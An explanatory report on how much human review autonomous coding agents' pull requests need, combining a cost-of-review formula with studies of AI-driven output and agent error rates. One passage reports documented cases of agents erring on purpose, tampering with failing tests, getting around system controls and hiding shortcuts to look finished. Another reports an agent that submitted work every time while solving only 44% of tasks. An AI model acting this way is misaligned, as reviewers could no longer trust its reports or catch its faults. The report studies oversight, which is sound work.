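# How much human review should autonomous coding agents receive?

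## Coding agents, human review and the costs to be balanced

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and submits code over many steps without a person directing each one. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Earlier programming assistants suggested the next few lines while a developer typed. An agent takes a request in ordinary language, reads the existing code, edits it, runs it, checks for errors and revises its work until it has a change to submit.

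Software teams have long asked a second person to read each change before it joins the shared code, a practice called code review. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, says this worked because senior engineers could read code faster than juniors could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning for it. Agents now write code faster than people can read it, so a team that uses them has to decide which changes a person checks, how closely, and when. Reading every change carefully can use up the time the agents saved, but reading none lets their errors reach customers.

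### The life of a code change

Suppose a customer complains that invoices issued late in the evening carry the wrong date. A developer passes the complaint to an agent. The agent searches the codebase (all the product's source files), finds the function that stamps the date, and rewrites a few lines. It then runs the tests, which are small programs that execute the code and compare the result with the expected one. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and revises its work. Its final output is a diff, a list of the lines removed and added.

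Next the agent opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that others can check before it is merged into the codebase. The tests usually run again on a separate machine, often alongside scans for security flaws. A second AI model may also read the diff. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated Claude reviewer at the company checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. A person may then read the diff, ask for corrections, and approve or reject it.

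After approval, the change is merged into the main copy of the code, which everyone else builds on. The team releases that copy to its users minutes or weeks later. If something goes wrong, the team can revert the change by merging another change that restores the old lines. A revert repairs the code but doesn't undo what the code has already done, so customers still have the misdated invoices.

A defect is an error in a change that the change's owner would want fixed if they knew about it. A change can pass its tests and still contain a defect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a run in which the tests pass and a reviewer has a compact diff, but no record shows whether the tests touched the relevant behaviour or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. An escaped defect is one that gets past review into the codebase or the running product, and the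 detection delay is the time until someone discovers it.

### How much new code AI writes

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports chief executive Sundar Pichai's full description of the code as AI-generated and "approved by engineers". The figure doesn't show how long engineers spend reviewing the code before they approve it.

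As of May 2026, Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines of code it merges to production to its AI model, Claude, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. This count is conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include machine-generated files that no human typed. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, an estimate that also covers scripts and experimental code. For OpenAI, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites an interview with co-founder Greg Brockman that gives a figure of 80%.

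The share of code generated by AI across the whole industry has not been measured. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure alongside a survey by Sonar, a firm that sells code-checking tools. Sonar's respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Sonar's is self-reported, covers an earlier year, and includes code that AI assisted but did not generate.

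The share of code written by AI is the wrong measure for deciding how much review is needed, because it cannot pass 100%, while the volume of code awaiting review can keep rising. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Pichai considered the share no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines measure quantity, not quality. A line count is less misleading as a rough guide to how much there is to read, and human code review has become a new bottleneck inside Anthropic. Anthropic also reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes)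 in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

### Where a person can intervene

Human review can start before any code exists, when the agent proposes a plan or a person writes one for it. A plan is quick to read, and discovering at this stage that the agent is about to build the wrong thing wastes the least work. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel and ships around 40 PRs a day. Chen has largely stopped reading code. He puts his effort into detailed plans, and an automated gate checks the results before they merge. Osmani adds that Chen works alone and has no ten-year-old system to maintain, and doubts that the method would work for a team with many users. Reviewing a plan also doesn't catch mistakes the agent makes in carrying it out.

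While the agent works, a person can approve or refuse single actions, such as deleting files or writing to a live database. For an irreversible action, this may be the only useful time to step in, because the damage can happen before any pull request exists. But approvals interrupt the work, and an agent that waits for permission at every command is no longer working on its own. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without treating a good record in one class as a reason to trust the agent in another, and always requiring approval for some actions. People also step in unasked to correct an agent's course. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that this was common among the company's own researchers. More than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

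In ordinary code review, the reviewer reads the change before it is merged. The reviewer can see the finished diff and the test results, and any defect has not yet reached anyone else's work. The value of the review depends on what happens after it. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but still let the change proceed, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops the change.

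A team can also let changes merge and audit a sample of them afterwards. This takes far fewer hours and can show whether the agents' work is getting better or worse, but the defects it finds are already in the codebase. The last option is to monitor the running system through error alarms, performance charts and customer complaints. This covers every change at once, but it misses faults that don't cause a visible failure, such as a wrong date on an invoice.

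Some teams have already shifted much of their attention to these later points. Bodkin and colleagues quote a guide by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, that describes stages of AI adoption. He places Anthropic at a stage where people step in only when something stands out. At the next stage, agents start most of the other agents, and hundreds or thousands run at a time.

### The decision as a sum of costs

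Osmani's advice is to match the effort of review to the cost of being wrong. Turning that into a calculation requires a common unit, and minutes of work will do. For each change that an agent submits:

cost per change = review time + repair of the defects found + escape cost of the defects missed

More reading raises the first cost and lowers the last. The aim is to minimize the total cost, which is different from minimizing the number of defects.

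A hypothetical team receives 1,000 agent-written pull requests a month, and one in ten contains a defect. When there is a defect, a reviewer takes 15 minutes on average to find it, and fixing it then takes half an hour. If the defect isn't found at that stage, tracing it, fixing it and cleaning up after it takes ten hours. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates from data, and a real team would have to substitute its own.

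| Quantity | Symbol | Value for this team |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate: share of changes with a defect before review | q | 10% |
| Review time: minutes a person spends checking one change | v | for the team to choose |
| Mean search time: average minutes of checking needed to find a defect that is present | m | 15 minutes |
| Escape cost: average cost of an escaped defect | L | 600 minutes |
| Repair cost: cost of fixing a defect found in review | R | 30 minutes |

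One more piece links time to results. Let F(v) be the share of defects that reviewers find when they spend v minutes on each change. It starts at zero and climbs towards one, faster when m is small. The cost per change is then

C(v) = v + q × R × F(v) + q × L × (1 − F(v))

With no review, v and F(v) are both zero, so only the last term is left. The expected loss is 10% of 600 minutes, or 60 minutes per change. Over a month, 100 defects escape and cause 1,000 hours of work, roughly what six people do full time.

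At the other extreme, if a reviewer spotted every defect instantly, the team would still spend 10% of 30 minutes, or 3 minutes per change, on repairs. Review can therefore save at most 57 minutes per change, which is q × (L − R). A found defect saves L − R rather than L because somebody has to fix it either way. Spending a full hour reviewing every change would leave this team worse off than no review, even if the reviewers never missed anything.

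Suppose a review between these extremes takes ten minutes and finds about half the defects. The team then spends 10 minutes on reading, 1.5 on repairs and 30 on the defects that get through, for a total of 41.5 minutes, compared with 60 without review. Whether a shorter or longer review would do better depends on the exact shape of F(v), which in turn depends on how reviewers search.

The no-review loss depends on the error rate and the escape cost only through their product. A team whose agents err in 1% of changes, with an escape cost of 6,000 minutes per defect, also loses 60 minutes per change without review. A falling error rate therefore doesn't justify less checking until the team knows the escape cost of the remaining errors.

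L also grows with the time it takes to detect the defect. If someone notices the misdated invoices an hour after release, a revert and a few apologies may be enough. After three months, the accounts may be based on the wrong dates and other code may depend on the faulty function. The 600 minutes is an average over quick and slow discoveries, and where a few failures cause more loss than all the others combined, even the average is hard to estimate.

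The formula makes other simplifications. It allows at most one defect per change, treats review as an effective gate, and assumes that reviewers never raise false alarms. It also leaves out the time a finished change spends waiting for a reviewer.

### Costs outside the formula

In the formula, an hour of reading that finds no defect is wasted. But people also learn how their system fits together by reading each other's changes, and Osmani counts this as a second job of review. Skipping review loses more of this understanding when an agent wrote the change, because there may be no human author who understood it. Osmani quotes a developer who described reviewing an agent's PR as being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Bodkin and colleagues, who quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", propose audits in which the people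 responsible for a piece of work must explain it without AI help. Part of the loss would eventually show up in the formula, since a team that no longer knows its own code will take longer to find and fix defects. But the effect comes late, so a team that set its review time from this month's numbers would read too little.

Accountability is harder to measure in minutes. When a payment system fails at night, someone has to answer for it, and as Osmani observes, "you cannot page a model at 3am". An organisation may reasonably want a named person to be responsible for a change even when it expects review to save nothing. But Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. An approver who has not read the diff also finds no defects.

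The formula also assumes that defects are accidental and that the error rate does not depend on what reviewers do. That assumption fails for an agent that errs on purpose or hides a shortcut to appear finished. Bodkin and colleagues list documented cases of such behaviour, including tampering with failing tests and getting around system controls. Such an agent could place its faults where people look least, and any cut in review would then change how many faults there are and how serious they are, as well as the share that gets through. A low measured error rate would offer little reassurance, since it includes only the defects that somebody found.

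## What coding agents add to output and to reviewers' work

The cost formula gives the loss on a single change. A team's monthly loss is that amount multiplied by the number of changes that month, and the time available to review each change is the reviewers' total time divided by the same number. Both therefore depend on how much more code people submit once they have agents. Published estimates range from a slowdown to nearly three times the output, and much of the variation comes from what the researchers chose to count.

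### What one developer produces

In the best-known early experiment, tasks took developers 19% longer with AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers worked on mature projects they had known for five years on average. When allowed AI, they mostly used tools built on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the study's abstract.

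A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 newcomers. Both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. AI probably speeds up the missing developers and tasks the most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is larger.

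People's own estimates are much higher. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Both estimates may be too high, since developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. The gap between speed and value still matters for review. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't that important to the project. If the researcher submits the dashboard as a pull request, somebody has to decide whether to read it. The cost formula ignores the value of a change, and it may be best not to submit work like this.

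In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) used company records, which don't depend on memory, to follow 16,223 Microsoft engineers through 43 weeks of 2025. They compared each engineer's weeks with one another. At equal coding and browser time, engineers completed 21% more PRs in weeks when they used GitHub's Copilot assistant lightly than in weeks when they didn't use it, 39% more with moderate use, and 40.5% more with heavy use.

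A good week could raise both Copilot use and output, so Heilman and colleagues ran several checks for this. An engineer's use of Copilot in Word, Teams and other office programs barely predicted their PRs, and their use of Copilot for coding barely predicted teammates' PRs. The checks can't rule out that engineers had easier tasks or were more motivated in heavy-use weeks. The increase in those weeks was largest for PRs touching seven or more files, at 70%. Engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' PRs in those weeks, so the extra output didn't come from doing fewer reviews. But Heilman and colleagues only counted reviews and didn't measure the time or attention that went into them.

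In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company announced a goal of using AI to double merged PRs per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 PRs by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of that increase. The median PR grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller PRs to meet the public target.

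To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences: they took the change in each developer's output after first using an AI tool and subtracted the change among developers whose use stayed the same in those months. By the main estimate, output rose about 12% when a developer started, and reached about 1.5 times the old level at the amount of use typical of April 2026. The rest of the doubling came to all developers at once in early 2026, and this method can't determine whether better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated caused it. If the comparison group is fair, AI therefore multiplied output at this company by between 1.5 and 2.09. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, which could make the comparison unfair. The estimated average effect of adoption also ranges from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method,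 so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### How much of the extra code ships

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the extra code as far as the release, the packaged version that users can install. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's usage records for more than 100,000 developers, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. The one-year gap makes it less likely that the comparison group was also using the tools.

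The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, supervised agents that edit code while the developer watches, and independent agents that work on a task alone and return a PR. The table shows how much each generation raised developers' output above its earlier level, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
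| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files touched | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not applicable | 30% |

The cumulative rise in commits is roughly 40% for the first generation of tools, 140% for the first two and 180% for all three. The autocomplete figure has some outside support. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found a 26% rise in completed tasks across 4,867 developers when three companies gave a similar tool to a random part of their staff. The combined figures are less reliable because they don't describe any actual group of people: the autocomplete users subscribed in 2022, while the agent users started in 2025.

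The percentages also give a casual contributor the same weight as a full-time engineer. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who averaged about 20 commits a week. A professional team would probably see a rise closer to 62%. Some of the measured rise may be due to people adopting new tools when they are busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool unrelated to AI, showed a lasting rise of 23%. The output data cover only public repositories, while most company code is private.

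Pull requests, the measure that matters most to reviewers, rise to about 2.5 times their old number, while releases rise to only 1.3 times theirs.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to a bottleneck. Before release, code passes through several stages that each require human work, such as checking it, fitting it to the rest of the system or deciding to ship it. If people can't do more of that work than before, writing code faster mostly leaves more code waiting.

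They put a number on this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Their estimate for AI-boosted code and human effort is 0.25, fairly close to the shoes. In their model, when the output of one stage grows by a factor x and human effort at the next stage doesn't change, output at the next stage grows by a factor

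y = [θ × x^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its incoming work rises by 1%. The best fit is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Using that as x gives a factor of 1.54 for files, compared with a measured factor of 1.51. Using each result as the next x gives 1.30 for commits (measured 1.36), 1.19 for PRs (1.11), 1.13 for projects (1.14) and 1.09 for releases (1.10). With these values of θ and σ, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10% if the later stages did not change.

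Agents also change the later stages, because they prepare commits and open PRs, and their effects there are larger than the formula predicts from lines of code alone. The formula's two parameters come from five data points on autocomplete, on the assumption that every stage works alike, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. A team also can't use the model to decide how much review it needs, because human effort in the model includes design and coordination as well as reading code, and an agent's output is assumed to be worth nothing until a person has reviewed it.

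The small rise in releases could have causes other than a bottleneck. A team that publishes every two weeks issues the same number of releases however much each one contains. Users also may not want much more software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The apps could be weak, or users could be too distracted to try them, in which case more reviewers would not help.

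Evidence from inside companies is thinner but points the same way. *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, by Chen and Stratton, describes a dispute over whether AI frees engineers for harder problems or only leads firms to demand more code. Jellyfish's summary of their main paper, which covers 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, reports that coding got faster and code quality didn't seem to suffer. But the number of features shipped didn't rise significantly, and there was no visible shift towards more valuable work. The result deserves only modest weight because the paper was still preliminary and Jellyfish supplied its data.

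DX's *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x* reports that PRs rose about 10% across a sample of companies between November 2024 and February 2026, while AI use rose 65%. DX left out teams that set PR targets for individual engineers. DX's figure is a useful check on the doubling that He and colleagues recorded at a company with a public target and no limit on spending for AI tools. He and colleagues suggest treating their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average.

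### What happened to review

At that company, the volume of PRs grew to 3.1 times its previous level, more than output per developer, because the number of active developers had also grown by roughly half. The number of reviewers grew by half too, but since each developer was producing more, each reviewer handled about twice as many PRs as before, and the PRs were longer.

| Share of PRs that received | Before the goal | End of the study |
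|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent approval (no written comment) | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total number of PRs was also growing. Combined with the 3.1-fold rise in volume, they imply that about nine times as many PRs had no human review. The number of PRs with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, though their share of all PRs fell. The median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while their silent approvals doubled.

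People may have approved the extra PRs with little review, but an approval without comments doesn't show how long the reviewer looked. Someone who reads for twenty minutes and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, and an automated reviewer may already have made the obvious ones. This company's coverage figures don't measure how many defects automated reviewers catch.

PRs that still got a written human comment took longer to merge after the surge. Before it, the slowest tenth of these PRs took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Times for the company as a whole recovered sooner because a smaller share of PRs got such comments. He and colleagues also found that, after allowing for author, month and size, AI-authored PRs took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. All these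 times include waiting, so they don't measure the review time v.

The company got past its bottleneck largely by letting about a third of its PRs go without a human reader. The cost formula can be used to estimate what any team would lose by doing the same. Suppose the hypothetical team once had enough reviewers to spend ten minutes on every change, but volume then outgrew the reviewers in the same proportion as at the company, 3.1 to 1.5, to reach 1,000 changes a month. The reviewers now have ten minutes for only 48% of changes. A change takes 41.5 minutes in total with a ten-minute review and 60 without one, so the average rises to 51 minutes. The shortage of reviewers adds about 160 hours a month, unless something else catches the defects that people would have found.

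### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

As review became thinner, the share of PRs that undo an earlier change fell slightly across the company and didn't rise among developers who adopted AI. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, since a surge in obvious breakages would have forced developers to revert more changes, but the revert rate is much weaker evidence that quality held steady.

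A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best repair. In symbols or in words, the revert rate is a product:

share of changes reverted = share with an escaped defect × share of those defects that people find and revert

The revert rate can stay the same while more defects get through, if people find and revert a smaller share of them. In the running example, a defect gets through in 5% of changes when every change has a ten-minute review, and in 7.6% when only 48% of changes are reviewed. If people used to find and revert one escaped defect in ten, the revert rate was 0.5%. If they now find and revert only one in fifteen, perhaps because fewer of them have read the code, the revert rate is still 0.5%, although the number of escaped defects has risen by half.

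The number of reverts can also rise while their share of PRs falls. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened an estimated 1.4 times as many reverts as before but 1.8 times as many PRs overall, so the share went down. Another weakness of the developer-level figure is that it counts the reverts a developer opens, which may undo someone else's mistake.

Many defects never lead to a revert. A developer who learns about the misdated invoices may correct the function in a new PR. Bug-fix PRs per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than PRs overall, but the data don't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones. To look for a link, He and colleagues checked what developers did in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-authored PR. The developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the test misses defects that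 surface after a month or that a colleague repairs.

The merge rate was also nearly flat, but that is even weaker evidence that quality held steady. If approval becomes easier to get, the share of PRs approved can stay the same while their quality falls.

### Why the estimates differ

Studies disagree partly because they measure output at different times after adoption. At He and colleagues' company, a study that stopped soon after adoption would have found a gain of about 12%, and one that ran until April 2026 would have found about 50%. The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. METR's first trial took place in mature projects, so its slowdown is less of an outlier than it looks. However, the newer repositories also use more modern programming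 languages, and the effects of age and language can't be fully separated in the data.

The choice of measure makes an even larger difference. The same supervised agents raise lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. Planning review capacity requires the number and size of pull requests, but deciding whether agents are worth their price requires a measure closer to what customers receive. Heilman and colleagues also hold coding time equal, so their estimate leaves out any extra work people do in the time the tool saves.

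Self-selection biases some estimates downward and others upward. METR's second trial lost enthusiasts who refused to work without AI, which lowers its estimate. Eager and productive people tend to adopt early, which raises estimates from studies of voluntary adopters. At He and colleagues' company, early adopters had much higher output than their colleagues before they used the tools. Afterwards, the heaviest users' output rose about threefold, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may have caused that gain, or more productive people may have had more occasion to use the tools.

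Researchers also disagree about why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues followed people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, and saw their gains jump when a stronger model, Opus 4.5, arrived in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, where the underlying model didn't change, showed no such growth. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use and that AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases. But few non-users were left for comparison by then, only 36 after the last release, and the study's method can't detect an improvement that reached everyone at once. The evidence for model improvements therefore seems somewhat stronger, though neither study is conclusive. The cause matters to a team planning its reviews because growth from accumulated use comes gradually, while a new model could raise the number of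 PRs within weeks.

These samples don't show what the most intensive users do now. Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository and had AI judges estimate how long each merged PR would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of estimated work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since people without AI would have built less or built differently. Even so, a reviewer may have to read more code from one contributor's day than anyone could have written by hand in that time.

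### What the studies add to the cost formula

A team can use these studies mainly to estimate how many changes to expect, and that number limits the average time its staff can spend reviewing each one. Counts of PRs contain no information about the error rate q or the search time m, and none of the studies estimates the escape cost L. Reverts at best suggest a minimum for the number of escaped defects, and even that minimum needs careful interpretation, because people also revert changes for reasons other than defects.

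None of these studies randomised the amount of review. METR and Cui and colleagues randomised access to AI, and the other researchers observed what people chose to do. At the company with the doubling goal, human review became rarer just as models improved, automated reviewers arrived and PRs grew longer, so a comparison over time can't isolate what the missing human reviews would have caught. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed PRs from the same month could also mislead. If the company let safer changes skip human review, as would be sensible, the reviewed PRs could show more defects afterwards even if review worked well. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether cutting human review did harm.

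A team can learn more by choosing at random which changes to review. Suppose the hypothetical team gives a ten-minute review to a random half of its 1,000 monthly changes and none to the rest. About 25 defects would escape from the reviewed half and 50 from the other. If the team later found all of them, one month of data would usually be enough to distinguish the difference from chance. If it found only one in ten, the monthly counts would be around 2.5 and 5, and it would need nine or ten months. On the example's figures, the team would also lose about 150 hours a month by skipping those reviews. It would therefore do better to search hard for defects in both halves than to wait for them to appear, and to limit the trial to changes whose failures are easy to repair.

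## How often agents err and what human reviewers catch

The cost formula requires the error rate q and the share of defects that reviewers find, but PR counts include neither. Nobody can observe either directly, because an undiscovered defect looks the same as correct code. Estimates of q therefore use proxies, such as rejected PRs or later bug fixes, and each proxy misses some defects.

### Rejections and corrections before the merge

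An early study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined how maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, received agents' work in the spring of 2025. It matched 567 PRs that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 projects with 567 that the same developers had made without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent PRs and 91.0% of the others. The 16% of agent PRs that they didn't merge is not an error rate, because they gave no explanation for 58 of the 91 rejections that the researchers classified, and in 11 more the team had chosen a different solution. Only one PR was clearly turned down for introducing a bug.

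*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) found more failures across five agents. The researchers read 353 rejected PRs and saw a clear failure in 35.7%, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicate work, and 33.1% had no visible reason. The sample came from a set of 9,799 PRs, of which maintainers rejected 37%, so they rejected about 13% of all the PRs for a clear failure. If every unexplained rejection was also due to a failure, the figure would be 25%.

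Merge rates differ too much between tools and tasks to measure quality. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports merge rates of 43% for Copilot's agent and 65% for Cursor's, and 84% for documentation but 55% for performance improvements. Part of the gap between tools comes from how people use them. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that Copilot can open a draft PR on its own, while Codex opens one only after a person approves. A developer can therefore discard a bad Codex change before it becomes a PR.

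The choice of projects can reverse a comparison between agents and humans. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers code that sets up servers and networks. Undisclosed agent PRs had a merge rate 8.5 percentage points higher than human PRs overall, but 4.0 points lower within the same repository, apparently because agents did more of their work in projects with higher merge rates.

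Corrections made before the merge are more informative, since they show that somebody found something to change. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, 45% of the merged agent PRs changed between submission and merge, compared with 41.5% of the human ones. At least 102 of the 475 merged agent PRs, or 21%, received a bug fix before the merge. The paper gives the number of revised PRs as both 214 and 226, so the count may be slightly off. Some of these fixes may have been further work on the older bug that the PR was meant to fix. The PR's author or the tests may also have found the problem before any reviewer did.

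Peralta and colleagues used a narrower measure, reviewer intervention, and found that 15.4% of merged agent PRs needed either a revision after feedback or a commit by the reviewer. These interventions mostly concerned missing tests, configuration and project conventions, not core functionality. Reviewers intervened in 29 of 49 Copilot PRs but only 1 of 167 Codex PRs. A gap this wide probably reflects the projects' habits more than the code.

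### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainer

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an automated grader runs tests to check whether an AI model has solved each one. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before.

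The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. After METR adjusted for this, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests were still not acceptable. The maintainers' main reasons were that a patch didn't properly solve the problem, broke other code, or was badly written. Poor style is not the kind of defect that takes ten hours to clean up. A team can count it as a defect, but then has to use a higher q and a lower escape cost L. Combining METR's "half" with the running example's 600 minutes would greatly overstate the loss.

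These maintainers accepted only 68% of the patches that earlier maintainers had accepted, so a rejection can also reflect the reviewer's taste. The cost formula does not account for this because it assumes that reviewers never raise false alarms.

METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, and style alone already accounted for a larger share of failures among the later Anthropic models in the sample. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training, which would make agents look better than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that some of the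 benchmark's tests are too strict because they were written for one particular solution and reject other valid ones. METR looked for this and found it in 1 of 27 problems.

An agent's own report can't replace a check of its work. Jarmak describes a set of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary could approve a change without knowing it is incomplete.

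### Repairs after the merge

Some defects are fixed only after a PR has been merged. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for PRs that repaired an earlier merged PR within 30 days. Among 4,505 agent PRs, 22.9% were followed by a bug fix that touched one of the same files. After people and an AI judge checked the links, only 4.5% had a fix that repaired the PR itself, so counting all later bug fixes to the same files would have overstated the problem about fivefold.

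In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories until May 2026. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares how often developers reverted commits by agents and by people in the same projects.

| Measure | Agents | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRs with a confirmed repair within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
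| Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Xia and Miller |
| Commits reverted: Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* |
| Commits reverted: Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* |
| Commits reverted: OpenHands | 1.4% | 1.0% | *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* |

(The first row uses a shorter period than the 4.5%, so that both groups cover the same dates.)

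These percentages are far below q because they leave out defects that reviewers caught or that nobody has found. The comparison between agents and people is more useful. Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed repair were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs as for human PRs (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Revert rates are higher for agents in some comparisons and lower in others. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) doesn't use reverts as a main outcome, because developers also undo changes when they redesign or reorganise code.

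Another approach is to trace each bug fix back to the change that caused the bug. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) did this for 2,275 agent PRs and as many human PRs, and found that agents had introduced bugs about as often as people or slightly less often. But when other researchers tested the tracing tool, only 39% of the changes it identified had caused the bug. That many false matches could easily hide a real difference between agents and people.

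Studies of how long code survives are even harder to interpret. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that developers modified agent code no sooner than human code in the same repositories. Code from supervised assistants, mainly Copilot and Codex, lasted longer than human code, but only when the analysis gave each PR equal weight. Popescu and colleagues found the opposite over the first three weeks, though the differences were small.

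Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on researchers' choices by running 88 versions of the analysis on 854,139 lines of code. For Devin, an agent that works largely alone, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed its code being modified sooner than human code when the analysis treated every line as independent. Only 3 did when the analysis accounted for lines in the same repository changing together. They also found that Xia and Miller's result on bug fixes depends on how researchers identify bug-fix commits, so the 4.0% and 2.7% in the table are less certain than they look.

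Survival would be a poor guide to q even if everyone measured it the same way. Developers rewrite correct code when requirements change, and *Will It Survive?* notes that code can stay untouched because nobody has found its defects yet.

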